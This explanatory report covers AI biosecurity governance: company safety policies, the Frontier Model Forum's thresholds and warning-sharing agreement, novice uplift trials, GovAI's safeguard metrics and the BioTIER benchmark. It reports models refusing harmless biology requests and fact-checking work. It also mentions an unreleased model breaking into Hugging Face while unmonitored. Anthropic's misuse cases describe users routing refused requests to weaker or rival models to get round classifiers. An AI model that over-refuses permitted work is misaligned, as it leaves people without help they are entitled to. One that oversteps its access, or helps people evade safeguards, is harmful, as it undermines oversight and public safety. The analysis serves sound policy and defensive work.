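Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, was stricter about rivals. The company would pause training if its models' abilities exceeded what its safeguards could handle, except in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe. The October 2024 version added a footnote closer to OpenAI's later clause. Anthropic might lower its requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Its reason was that its own contribution to the risk would be small. If it lowered its requirements, it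 would acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the rival.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and most of the demanding safeguards for future models are now among the recommendations. Anthropic promised to match or exceed its competitors' safety efforts and to publish regular reports on the risks of its models. It would delay development if it judged both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

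Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody for the company to stop training models while its competitors went ahead. Anthropic gave further reasons in its announcement. Tests often showed that a model was too capable to call safe but did not clearly prove it was dangerous, which made it hard to persuade others to act. Politicians had little interest in regulation. And a company working alone might not be able to put in place the safeguards Anthropic had planned for the most dangerous models.

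Chris Painter of METR replied in the same article that he understood the change but worried about losing the fixed thresholds, which give a company a definite point at which it must pause and assess the danger. Without them, he feared, danger could grow gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Kaplan's argument is much stronger when applied to stopping training than to keeping biological safeguards. If one company stops training, its rivals may catch up in months and the world may be no safer. But a company can keep its biology classifier running without stopping training, and Anthropic did keep its existing biological protections. Its policy would, however, require less than before for more dangerous models later.

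The new condition about leading the race is also weaker than it may look, because the top companies are close together and several could sincerely believe that another was ahead. A company that had clearly fallen behind would have no duty to delay, although it may be the most tempted to cut corners. "Match or exceed" has a similar problem. It stops Anthropic from being the first to weaken its safeguards, but it sets no minimum that Anthropic must keep if the others weaken theirs.

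The episode supports the first section's pessimistic view of pledges in general. Anthropic had made the most explicit promise of any leading company and built much of its reputation on it, yet it withdrew the promise once keeping it looked burdensome. To its credit, it did so openly and had not already broken the promise.

### Costly steps without a prior promise

Nine months later, Anthropic paused anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the company, announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. No incident had forced the delay. Anthropic also took a step more relevant to biology, pausing the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. This is close to what a strict safety policy would have required, and Anthropic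 did it while rivals were free to keep releasing models.

Amodei thinks such steps spread through what he calls a "Race to the Top". When new recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he tells them to say so to the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such conversations, the other companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He sees similar pressure from customers and the media. In the two-company example, a company that keeps its safeguards gains staff and customers, which raises its payoff for keeping them. The evidence is one chief executive's account of his own recruiting, so it's hard to know how large the effect is. It is probably stronger for practices that engineers admire than for biology filters, which annoy some of the customers who notice them.

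Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that leading also speeds up the field. He still rejects stopping AI development because he believes authoritarian states must not get there first and the benefits are large. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls the essay a step in the right direction but argues for pausing research as soon as possible and seeking a deal with China. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. That estimate doesn't cover the pause on releases. Having a working filter in place before a model goes on sale directly reduces the biological risk from that model, whatever the overall pace of development.

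OpenAI has also accepted delays. According to Constantin, in August it paused about two weeks of training and began requiring its most capable training runs to use a new form of monitoring that takes roughly 20 percent extra computing. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Most of this evidence concerns cyberattacks and models that escape control, so it applies only indirectly to biology. It does show that a leading company will sometimes make substantial sacrifices for safety when a rival could take advantage.

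Neither company wants to rely on that. In a proposal for shared rules, OpenAI argued that a developer that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026)). OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls for companies to act together, combined with government intervention. Amodei's essay also outlines legislation, including mandatory risk assessments, testing and audits.

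While it lasts, a pause that a company didn't promise in advance protects the public as well as a promised one. But it reassures rivals less, because they could not have predicted it and cannot tell when it will end. Anthropic has made its conduct somewhat easier to observe by admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access like an employee's, but the company itself decides when its filters are good enough.

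### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind published its first policy a few days before the Seoul summit, and the remaining large American developers followed later. Meta published its policy in February 2025, a week before the Paris summit and after it had released several generations of its open-weight Llama models. Elon Musk's xAI met the deadline with a draft that applied only to future models. It promised a final version within three months but took about six, and released Grok 4 in the meantime. The table gives the biological provisions in the policies of Google DeepMind (September 2025), Meta (February 2025) and xAI (August 2025).

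| Company | First policy | Biological threshold or test | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | The model gives people with low or medium resources enough uplift to add harm on a severe scale | Approve a written safety argument before general release |
| Meta | February 2025 | "High" if the model helps significantly towards a catastrophe, "critical" if it uniquely enables one | Hold back release at "high"; stop development at "critical" if it cannot reduce the risk |
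| xAI | Draft in February 2025, final in August 2025 | The model answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | Keep the answer rate below that limit, partly by filtering requests |

Company safety policies use quite different kinds of rule. Google DeepMind and Meta first assess how dangerous the model is. Google DeepMind applied its threshold in August 2025, when it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached an early-warning level for uplift (the added help a model gives someone trying to cause harm), and it added safeguards as a precaution.

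xAI's main test is how often the finished system answers questions that it shouldn't. This is the nearest that any of the three comes to a standard in the sense used earlier, since it has a number that a company can fail to meet. The number is only as good as the list of questions, though. Easy questions that any model would refuse could bring the rate well below 1 in 20 while the serious ones got through. xAI also chooses the list and runs the test.

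In a February 2025 revision of its policy, Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This is looser than OpenAI's clause because it sets no conditions for backing out. In Meta's framework, rivals matter because of the word "uniquely". If people could already cause the same catastrophe with another company's model, Meta's model would not uniquely enable it. A competitor's careless release could therefore lower a Meta model's risk rating without any change in the model. OpenAI avoids this when it measures capability by using a 2021 baseline, but it still takes rivals into account when it judges safeguards.

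Meta has since introduced an Advanced AI Scaling Framework with Muse Spark, a closed model released in April 2026. It reported using filtered training data, safety training and system-level safeguards against biological and chemical misuse. Keeping the model closed probably matters more for biosecurity than any change in policy wording, because Meta can then run a classifier around the model and close accounts.

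Five companies use five different thresholds, so nobody can easily tell whether one has fallen below another. This is partly why they have tried to agree on a common threshold through the Frontier Model Forum.

### How much the policies promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that promotes risk management in AI, tried to measure what the twelve published policies commit companies to. They drew up 65 weighted criteria from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and scored each policy on all of them. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and addresses risks, and who is in charge.

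Anthropic came first with 34 percent and Cohere, a Canadian developer, came last with 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. These scores are low partly because the benchmark is demanding. It comes from industries with decades of practice, and one of the researchers had helped devise the framework behind it. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent. At least one competitor had already adopted each of those practices, so companies can't easily dismiss them as impractical.

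Independent oversight was among the weakest areas. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and the median score for having a senior executive dedicated to risk was also zero. Only Anthropic described such a role in detail. Both are internal checks, which are easier to arrange than outside ones. OpenAI's framework leaves the company considerable discretion over outside testing. OpenAI promises to work with third parties to test a model's dangerous abilities only if it decides that a release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It makes a similar conditional promise about outside tests of its safeguards. The policy therefore allows a release with no outside testing.

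Stelling and colleagues also found that all twelve companies scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like a pause. Several measured risk relative to competitors, and the researchers warned that this could let the whole industry weaken its standards. Some revised policies weakened earlier commitments without a clear explanation. This makes it harder for a rival to tell an honest change from a retreat, as Askell and colleagues warned.

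The study acknowledges that it grades written policies rather than conduct. A company may do more or less than its policy promises. For example, when OpenAI's unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, the company was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Nobody could have learned that from the policy. Researchers have separately scored how well companies kept their 2023 pledges to the White House. The study's scores are also a year old, so Anthropic's first place is for a policy that still contained its promise to pause.

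Written promises have begun to carry some legal force. A California law, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety policy and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of that policy. That is a small sum for a company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI, and Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what would count as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to make vague promises, because precise ones create more legal risk. A company that writes only that it "may consider" a pause, for example, has made almost no commitment it could violate.

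## The Frontier Model Forum: a common danger threshold and shared warnings

Six of the companies with their own safety policies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the AI industry's nearest equivalent to the DNA suppliers' consortium. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's *Publications*. Member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on the board that oversees its director. The Forum's *Our mission* lists its three jobs as identifying good safety practice, advancing the science behind it, and helping companies and governments share information about risks. It does not lobby, but it comments on government proposals and testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026.

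The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* requires a new member to be able to build or deploy frontier models at scale, to have a record of taking safety seriously and to be willing to contribute. Companies some distance behind the leaders could meet the first requirement, because the Forum counts a model as "frontier" if it outperforms everything that has been widely available for at least a year. Even so, the Forum had only six members in May 2026, and xAI, Mistral AI and the Chinese developers were not among them.

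### One threshold in six wordings

In May 2025 the Frontier Model Forum compared its members' safety policies and found that they shared a core biological threshold. The Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) says a model crosses this threshold if it significantly helps people with little scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy a biological threat, compared with the other resources they could use.

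The Forum also considered other kinds of threshold. A numerical limit on risk, such as a maximum probability of a mass-casualty attack, would address the danger most directly, but nobody can estimate that probability reliably. The amount of computing used in training is easy to measure but is a poor guide to what a model can do in biology. A capability threshold is a compromise between the two.

The members' own wordings of the threshold differ in which threat actors they cover and what they compare the model with. The table follows the Forum's summary of the policies as of May 2025.

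| Company | Whom the model would help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other publicly available research or tools |
| Anthropic | People with a basic science or engineering background | Online resources of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Someone with few resources | No baseline in the wording |
| Meta | Small groups with low or moderate skills | Research or tools available now |
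| Microsoft | Someone with few skills | No baseline in the wording |
| OpenAI | A novice with a basic technical background | Tools available in 2021 |

These differences could lead two members to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose that 5 in 100 novices could complete a difficult laboratory procedure with the tools of 2021, 10 in 100 with what is publicly available today, and 15 in 100 with a new model. (These numbers are invented.) The model triples the success rate relative to OpenAI's baseline but increases it by only half relative to Amazon's. If both companies considered a doubling significant, only OpenAI would conclude that the model had crossed the threshold.

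In practice neither company has to take a position on a doubling, because the policies use words such as "significant", "meaningful" and "material" without a number. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that this leaves the decision to each developer's judgement and makes companies hard to compare. It also calls the choice of baseline an open question, because a fixed year such as OpenAI's 2021 keeps the standard from slipping but becomes less realistic over time.

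The Forum is a little more specific about evidence. It advises companies to decide on the basis of several kinds of test, since one result is unlikely to settle the matter, and it names five abilities as strong indicators that a model has crossed the threshold:

- reasoning about possible biological threats at an expert's level;
- helping someone acquire materials and equipment;
- helping with design, for example by solving problems in a laboratory procedure;
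- helping with release;
- carrying out biological research by itself.

A company can look for these abilities with question sets, with experts who try to get dangerous help from the model, or with uplift studies, in which people attempt the same task with and without AI. The Forum says that nobody yet knows which combination of results is enough, and that information alone may not make up for the lack of a laboratory or materials. It therefore wants companies to treat the threshold mainly as a signal to investigate further or add safeguards.

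Panjabi, the former White House biosecurity official, argues that a threshold is useful only if people agree beforehand on how to respond when it is crossed. When bird flu killed a girl in Cambodia in 2023, his team had already decided that sustained spread between people would require an immediate briefing for the president. They found no such spread and did not wake him. He thinks AI crossed a biological threshold in 2026 and that no response followed because nobody had agreed on one. The Forum's members have roughly agreed on a threshold, but each still chooses its own response.

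### A list of safeguards with no minimum

The Forum's July 2025 list of safeguards has a similar limitation. It groups them by whether they limit what a model knows, shape how it behaves, detect and block dangerous use, control who gets access, or help governments and others defend themselves. It also separates model-level and system-level safeguards from societal ones outside an AI company's control, such as restrictions on the supply of materials.

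The list shows that in mid-2025 all six members' policies mentioned two fairly basic safeguards, refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers. Only some mentioned specially trained classifiers, the removal of dangerous material from training data, reviews of suspicious accounts, or a gradual release that starts with a small group of users. The Forum still classed identity checks as experimental, although Anthropic has since begun to set up trusted access for vetted biologists.

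The Frontier Model Forum recommends combining several imperfect safeguards that fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose refusal training and a classifier each miss one dangerous request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. But if the same rewording works against both, the combination may still miss nearly one in ten. Two companies that list the same safeguards could therefore differ almost tenfold in how many dangerous requests they let through, and the list would not show which company lets through more.

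The Forum says that the list is not prescriptive and makes no claim about which combination of safeguards is best, because researchers are still working out how to measure whether safeguards withstand determined attempts to defeat them. It also warns that one company's safeguards may become obsolete if other developers train equally capable models without safeguards.

Each member therefore still decides how much uplift is significant, what baseline to use, how much evidence it needs, and which safeguards to add and how strong to make them. The briefs also don't rule out clauses such as OpenAI's, which let a company relax its requirements when a rival does. They give the members a shared vocabulary, but a company could weaken its classifier and still follow every recommendation.

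That vocabulary is useful because companies cannot negotiate a standard until they agree on what it should cover. Some members now seem to want more than a shared vocabulary. In September 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relayed a report that the three companies were planning a new body modelled on FINRA, the American brokerage industry's self-regulator, which can fine brokers and bar them from the business.

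### A trial with 153 novices

"Significantly" is the hardest word in the threshold to define, and the Forum has funded research that might help. Its *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) records more than $10 million in grants through its partnership with the AI Safety Fund. One grant supported the Virology Capabilities Test, for which SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, wrote 322 questions on practical problems in virus research. Such a test is quick to run on every new model, but it measures how well the model answers questions, not what a person can do with the model's help, which is what the threshold concerns.

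To measure that directly, the Forum and Sentinel Bio, the pandemic-prevention funder that also works on DNA screening, funded a large laboratory study. The Forum's *Grant-Making to Address AI-Bio Risk Challenges* announced the design in June 2025. Novices would attempt a multi-step laboratory procedure, one group with AI and the other with only the internet, and an advisory board of biosafety and national security experts would review the results before publication. Less than two weeks later, the research nonprofit Active Site began a trial with the same two funders and essentially the same design. This trial, now complete, is almost certainly the study the Forum announced.

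*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) reports the results. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They could attend 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They attempted five tasks, three of which together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a virus that cannot reproduce by itself, and they told participants what to achieve but not how. The scientists who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

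Seventy-six participants could use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Switching off the classifiers suits a test of a capability threshold, but it means the results do not show how much the public versions would have helped.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 percent) completed all three core tasks, against five in the internet group (6.6 percent), a difference too small to mean anything. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest gap was in growing human cells, where 69 percent of the AI group and 55 percent of the internet group succeeded. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied a novice's chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that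 AI lowered the chance of success, to 2.62.

Whether the models of mid-2025 had crossed the Forum's threshold therefore depends on how large an increase "significantly" means, and the Forum has not set a number. Based on the trial, they are unlikely to have crossed it if the word means a tripling, but they may well have if a 40 percent increase is enough. The trial's results are inconclusive for a doubling.

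A larger trial would have narrowed the range. The team had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 12 and 27 percent. Because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* notes that one or two lucky participants could have changed the main result.

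The participants also had only eight weeks, whereas Anthropic's wording assumed an attacker with money and up to a year to spend, so the trial may understate what a patient novice could do. On the other hand, Active Site gave them a working laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to find without attracting attention.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found a much larger uplift in tests on a computer, where novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Most participants were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so those without AI may not have tried especially hard, but that can hardly explain the whole gap between 4.16 and 1.4. A company would therefore find a much larger uplift if it relied on the computer tasks than if it relied on the laboratory. The Forum's advice to gather several kinds of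 evidence doesn't cover what to do when the results conflict.

### Why the novices failed

One popular explanation for the laboratory result was that novices lacked tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people gain by doing experiments and that a chatbot cannot easily put into words. If that was the main obstacle, better models might not help novices much more than the old ones did.

In November 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* challenged this explanation. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, of SecureBio and the American research institute RAND, reviewed the participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They focused on a task in which participants first had to choose the right pieces of DNA and the right method for joining them, and then do the work by hand. The first part needs only a computer, so AI should have been good at it.

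Of the 77 people in the AI group, 60 requested materials, and the original study recorded 56 of them as requesting the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, or 21 percent of the 56, and it looked as if most of the others had known what to do but failed at the lab work.

But many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of which were right. According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four had the right pieces but the wrong method. Of the remaining 29, whose plans could have worked, 12 (41 percent) succeeded. Poor advice from the models had evidently stopped many participants before their manual skill mattered.

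The 41 percent probably overestimates what all 60 could have achieved. People who found a workable plan may also have been more careful or more able in the laboratory, and Rodriguez and colleagues accept that the others might have failed anyway. As an upper estimate, if all 60 had started with a workable plan and 41 percent had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That is 32 percent of the whole AI group, compared with the 18 percent of the internet group who succeeded.

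This matters for newer models because AI companies have been good at removing planning mistakes. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the serious mistakes their predecessors made in the trial, and that they cope better with the badly written questions novices tend to ask. A repeat of the trial could therefore find a larger uplift even if the novices were just as clumsy, but how much larger is unknown. The reanalysis covers one task in detail, and no trial of the same size seems to have reported results for 2026 models, though Active Site intends to repeat its study.

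SecureBio scientists Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak had already argued in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience is a poor safeguard. The trial gives that view some support, since more than half of the internet group managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult. But about 94 percent of all participants failed to complete the core tasks even though all the equipment was provided, which gives some support to the opposite view.

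Laboratory trials are also slow. This one ended in August 2025, its results came out six months later, and the reanalysis followed nine months after that. By then, the companies had replaced the models. Semafor's *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (2026), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, notes that risks are harder to assess in biology than in cybersecurity. A tester can check on a computer within hours whether a model can break into a system. In biology, a company has to decide on safeguards, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025, before anyone can know how much its new model helps people in a laboratory.

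New products may make the problem worse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that an AI agent connected to specialised biological software may have abilities that testers miss when they examine the two separately. Novices in the trial had to carry out each step themselves and ask good questions, and agents reduce the need for both.

### An agreement to share warnings

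The Forum's other main contribution is a way for competitors to warn one another. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes a voluntary agreement that all its members signed in March 2025. The agreement covers information about weaknesses in models and their safeguards, threats such as attempts to gain unauthorised access, and dangerous abilities, including biological ones. If one company discovers a type of request that defeats its classifier, for example, it can tell the other five before somebody tries it on them.

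Competitors need a formal agreement to share this information, partly because antitrust law restricts what they can discuss and because they want to protect trade secrets. The Forum spent about a year working out the agreement's scope and legal protections with its members' lawyers. The agreement lets recipients use the information to improve their safeguards, monitoring, tests and safety research, but not to make their products more competitive.

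Eleven months later, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged security weaknesses, sets of requests that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures. The Forum had also used the agreement to write guidance, with accompanying test data, on how models should answer biological questions that could be used for good or harm. It planned to try sharing with AI companies outside its membership. In May 2026 it was still working on that expansion and said the first year's exchanges had led to concrete improvements at member companies.

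Those claims are hard to check. The Forum hasn't said how many warnings its members exchanged, how many concerned biology or how quickly anyone acted on them. Some secrecy is unavoidable, because a published list of weaknesses would help people who want to exploit them. The Forum's *AI-Bio Workstream* says that it publishes material about biology only after experts have reviewed it. But the Forum could publish the number of warnings without revealing their contents.

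Companies have a clearer reason to cooperate on warnings than on the strength of their safeguards. In the two-company example, a company that keeps its safeguards may lose customers to one that drops them. But a company that shares a warning loses very little, and if its rival does the same, both are better protected.

Still, companies may withhold information because they fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage and legal liability, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The paper argues that voluntary sharing should stay separate from mandatory government reporting, because companies will share less if telling a competitor about a problem also obliges them to tell a regulator. It would limit mandatory reports to clearly defined incidents and leave near misses to voluntary sharing.

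This position has some merit, because near misses are useful to other engineers and companies would be foolish to volunteer them if each one led to an investigation. It also suits an organisation funded by AI companies. Under this division, outsiders would learn about serious incidents, but most early signs of trouble would stay among six companies.

The agreement improves the companies' defences against dangerous users but does little to show whether members are keeping their own safeguards in place. None of its three categories covers a company's decision to loosen its own classifier or exempt a large customer. A rival might learn of such a change by accident, from a report of a weakness, but the permitted uses don't include exposing another member or holding it to a promise. These limits probably make members more willing to share.

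### Five cases from Anthropic

The five biological cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 show why companies need to share such warnings with each other. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) does not name the people, institutions or countries involved. The people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they meant harm.

The first case began in May 2026, when Anthropic's classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research on a mosquito-borne virus, to be done at a military institute. Anthropic's investigators found that the request came through a platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer service. The platform's developer had noticed that Claude refused some of these customers' questions and had arranged for a competitor's model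 to answer them.

Anthropic banned the accounts and told the affected AI companies and government authorities what it had found. The operator returned within days under other identities. Over the following weeks, the developer changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions to more permissive models instead of Claude, and the virus research continued. Anthropic's safeguards had blocked the requests they were built to stop, but the scientists could still get answers from other models.

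In the second case, a researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of its weakest ones, which had lighter safeguards. Anthropic judges that these gave mostly clerical help. Anthropic could see what was happening because the researcher was still using its models. When somebody moves to another company's model, the first company can't see what they do there, and the second doesn't know what they did before.

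The classifiers largely let the other three cases through. In one, Claude Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on pox viruses in about an hour for a customer of another reseller. The stated aim was to weaken a virus, a normal step towards a vaccine, but the same knowledge could help someone strengthen one. The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins with plausible medical uses. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, but these users were skilled scientists studying new molecules. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot judge intent in such work and that only trusted access would make the work reasonably safe.

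A warning from another company is particularly useful in cases like these, because no single request looks alarming. The concern came from the combination of the subject, the institution and the effort to hide who was asking. A second company that saw only a few ordinary questions about toxins would have little reason to look closer unless another company had told it about the other signs.

Under the Forum's agreement, Anthropic could share such a warning with only five other companies. Anthropic does not identify the competitor whose model answered the refused questions. If that competitor belonged to the Forum, the legal arrangements for sharing the details already existed; otherwise, Anthropic had to rely on direct contact and the competitor's goodwill. If the platform had turned to an open-weight model running on its own computers, no developer could have acted on the warning. The operator's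 quick return also suggests that a list of banned accounts goes out of date almost immediately, so companies would have to describe patterns of behaviour as well.

Wider sharing of warnings could harm honest scientists. A biologist wrongly refused by one company can ask a different model, but if a mistaken suspicion spread to every major developer, the same biologist could lose access to all the best models at once. Such mistakes would be easy to make. When Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions in hostile states, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. The Forum's published accounts of the agreement do not mention any way for a scientist to find out about a warning or contest it.

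## A proposed common measure of how well safeguards work

The Frontier Model Forum's members roughly agree on when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger biological safeguards, but not on how to tell whether those safeguards work. In June 2026, GovAI, an AI policy research nonprofit, published *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* by Bhuvana Sudarshan and Luca Righetti. The report finds no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work, compare them across companies, or decide how much stronger they should become as models improve.

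Without such a measure, disputes about safeguards are hard to settle. When Anthropic released Claude Fable to the public, some people feared that users could get past its safeguards. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* says that government officials improvised and passed on their concerns informally. Those fears seem to have been mainly about hacking, but a dispute about the biology classifier would also have been hard to settle, because Anthropic and the officials had not agreed on a test whose result they would both accept.

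### What GovAI recommends

GovAI makes seven recommendations under four principles: comparability across companies, attention to how a company offers its model, safeguards that change over time, and protection of legitimate science.

Companies would test their safeguards on shared benchmarks, or sets of test requests, so that results can be compared. They would report how often the safeguards block dangerous requests and how often they wrongly refuse harmless ones. They would report these results separately for each category of biological risk, since a good average can hide a category that the safeguards barely cover. They would also report, in a standard form, how easily someone can bypass the safeguards and how the model performs once they are bypassed.

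GovAI also wants a separate judgement for each major way a company offers a model, because different customers and platforms may get different safeguards. A company that tested only its public chatbot could miss weaker safeguards on a version it sells to businesses.

Safeguards would then have to improve as models become more capable. Under a typical safety policy, the requirements rise only when a model crosses a threshold, and the next threshold may be far off. GovAI wants companies to specify how the requirements rise in between. For example, if a new model makes each dangerous answer twice as useful to an attacker, the safeguards must let through half as many such answers to keep the risk the same. Companies would also report how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge.

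GovAI's last two recommendations are to give vetted researchers trusted access as models become more capable, and to add oversight wherever a company relaxes the model's own refusals. For example, a company might let a virologist ask questions the model would otherwise refuse, but keep fuller records of what the virologist does. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) makes the related argument that controlling who gets specialised biological software also provides a foundation for overseeing how people use it.

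Under most of these recommendations, a company would report something, which is easier than reaching a set score. In the two-company example, these recommendations would raise p, the chance of detection, but not F, the loss that follows detection.

### Two filters and one million requests

An example shows why GovAI asks for data on false refusals as well as blocked requests. Suppose a company receives one million biology requests, of which 100 are dangerous, and can choose between two filters. Filter A blocks 99 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 5 percent of harmless ones. Filter B blocks 95 percent of dangerous requests and wrongly refuses 0.5 percent of harmless ones. The table compares both filters with no filter.

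| | Filter A | Filter B | No filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests missed | 1 | 5 | 100 |
| Harmless requests refused | about 50,000 | about 5,000 | 0 |
| Share of dangerous requests stopped | 99% | 95% | 0% |
| Share of all requests handled correctly | 95.0% | 99.5% | 99.99% |
| Average of the success rates on dangerous and harmless requests | 97.0% | 97.25% | 50% |

Each of the last three rows is a plausible single score, but they rank the options differently. Filter A scores highest on dangerous requests stopped. Having no filter scores highest on all requests handled correctly, because dangerous requests are so rare that ignoring them hardly affects the total. The two filters score almost the same on the average, although Filter A refuses ten times as many harmless requests and the other filter misses five times as many dangerous ones.

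The choice between A and B depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false refusal. A stops four more dangerous requests than B but refuses about 45,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 11,250 for each additional dangerous request stopped. If a false refusal wastes a dollar of someone's time, A is better when a missed request does more than $11,250 of harm on average. Suppose one missed request in a million contributes to an attack that costs $100 billion. The average harm is then $100,000, and A is clearly better. If only one in a hundred million does, the average harm is $1,000, and B is better. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and using a single score would fix the tradeoff without any discussion of it.

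A company's incentives also differ from the public's. It hears from the users affected by the 45,000 extra refusals, and some of them leave, while the four extra misses will probably never affect its finances. Competition therefore pushes companies from A towards B and beyond, because a filter that caught only 80 percent of dangerous requests but almost never inconvenienced customers might sell even better.

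Publishing both rates would make that drift visible. It would also have helped rivals judge Anthropic's August 2026 classifier update. If false refusals on a shared benchmark had fallen while the share of dangerous requests blocked stayed level, rivals would have had good reason to believe the classifier had improved.

### BioTIER, a benchmark that reports both rates

A month after GovAI's report, SecureBio released a benchmark close to what the first recommendation describes. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which cites GovAI's report, tested 52 models from ten developers with 542 requests. Fifteen specialists wrote the requests by hand and sorted them into three sets. A model should refuse 249 of them for everyone, refuse another 149 for the general public but answer them for vetted scientists, and answer the remaining 144 for anyone. Each model received each request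 ten times, and three other AI models voted on whether each reply contained what was requested.

The share of dangerous requests refused, across both restricted sets, ranged from 5.6 percent for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3 percent of the harmless requests, the lowest of any model, while most models answered over 98 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 94.9 percent of the dangerous requests, 1.5 points less than Sonnet 4.6, but answered at least 86 percent of the harmless ones, about ten points more. This trade-off is a little like filter B's.

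SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* takes this as a sign that the tradeoff has limits. Cautious models mostly made mistakes on harmless questions close to dangerous subjects, so distinguishing the two more clearly could reduce both kinds of error. The best evidence for that view comes from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its refusal rate for dangerous requests rose from 45.5 percent to 73.5 percent between May and July 2026, while its answers to harmless ones barely changed.

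However, the benchmark's false-refusal rate is probably higher than the rate customers experience, because 10 of the 24 themes in the harmless set are deliberately close to the boundary, and such questions are surely rarer in ordinary use. Suppose a filter refuses a fifth of harmless questions near the boundary and no other harmless questions. It would score 8 percent false refusals on a test where 40 percent of the harmless questions are near the boundary, but customers would see a rate of only 0.4 percent if 2 percent of their harmless questions were.

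The refusal rate can be far higher than average, though, for people who work near the boundary. In *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk*, Turner (2026) describes using AI agents to fact-check a review of biosecurity research. Nearly every model Turner tried refused at some point because the manuscript discussed safeguards and how people evade them, so Turner checked the facts by hand.

BioTIER also supports GovAI's case for breaking results down by subject. One theme made up 42 to 45 percent of the dangerous requests that the four most cautious models wrongly answered, and most of the 52 models answered every request in it. An overall score of 95 percent would not have shown this.

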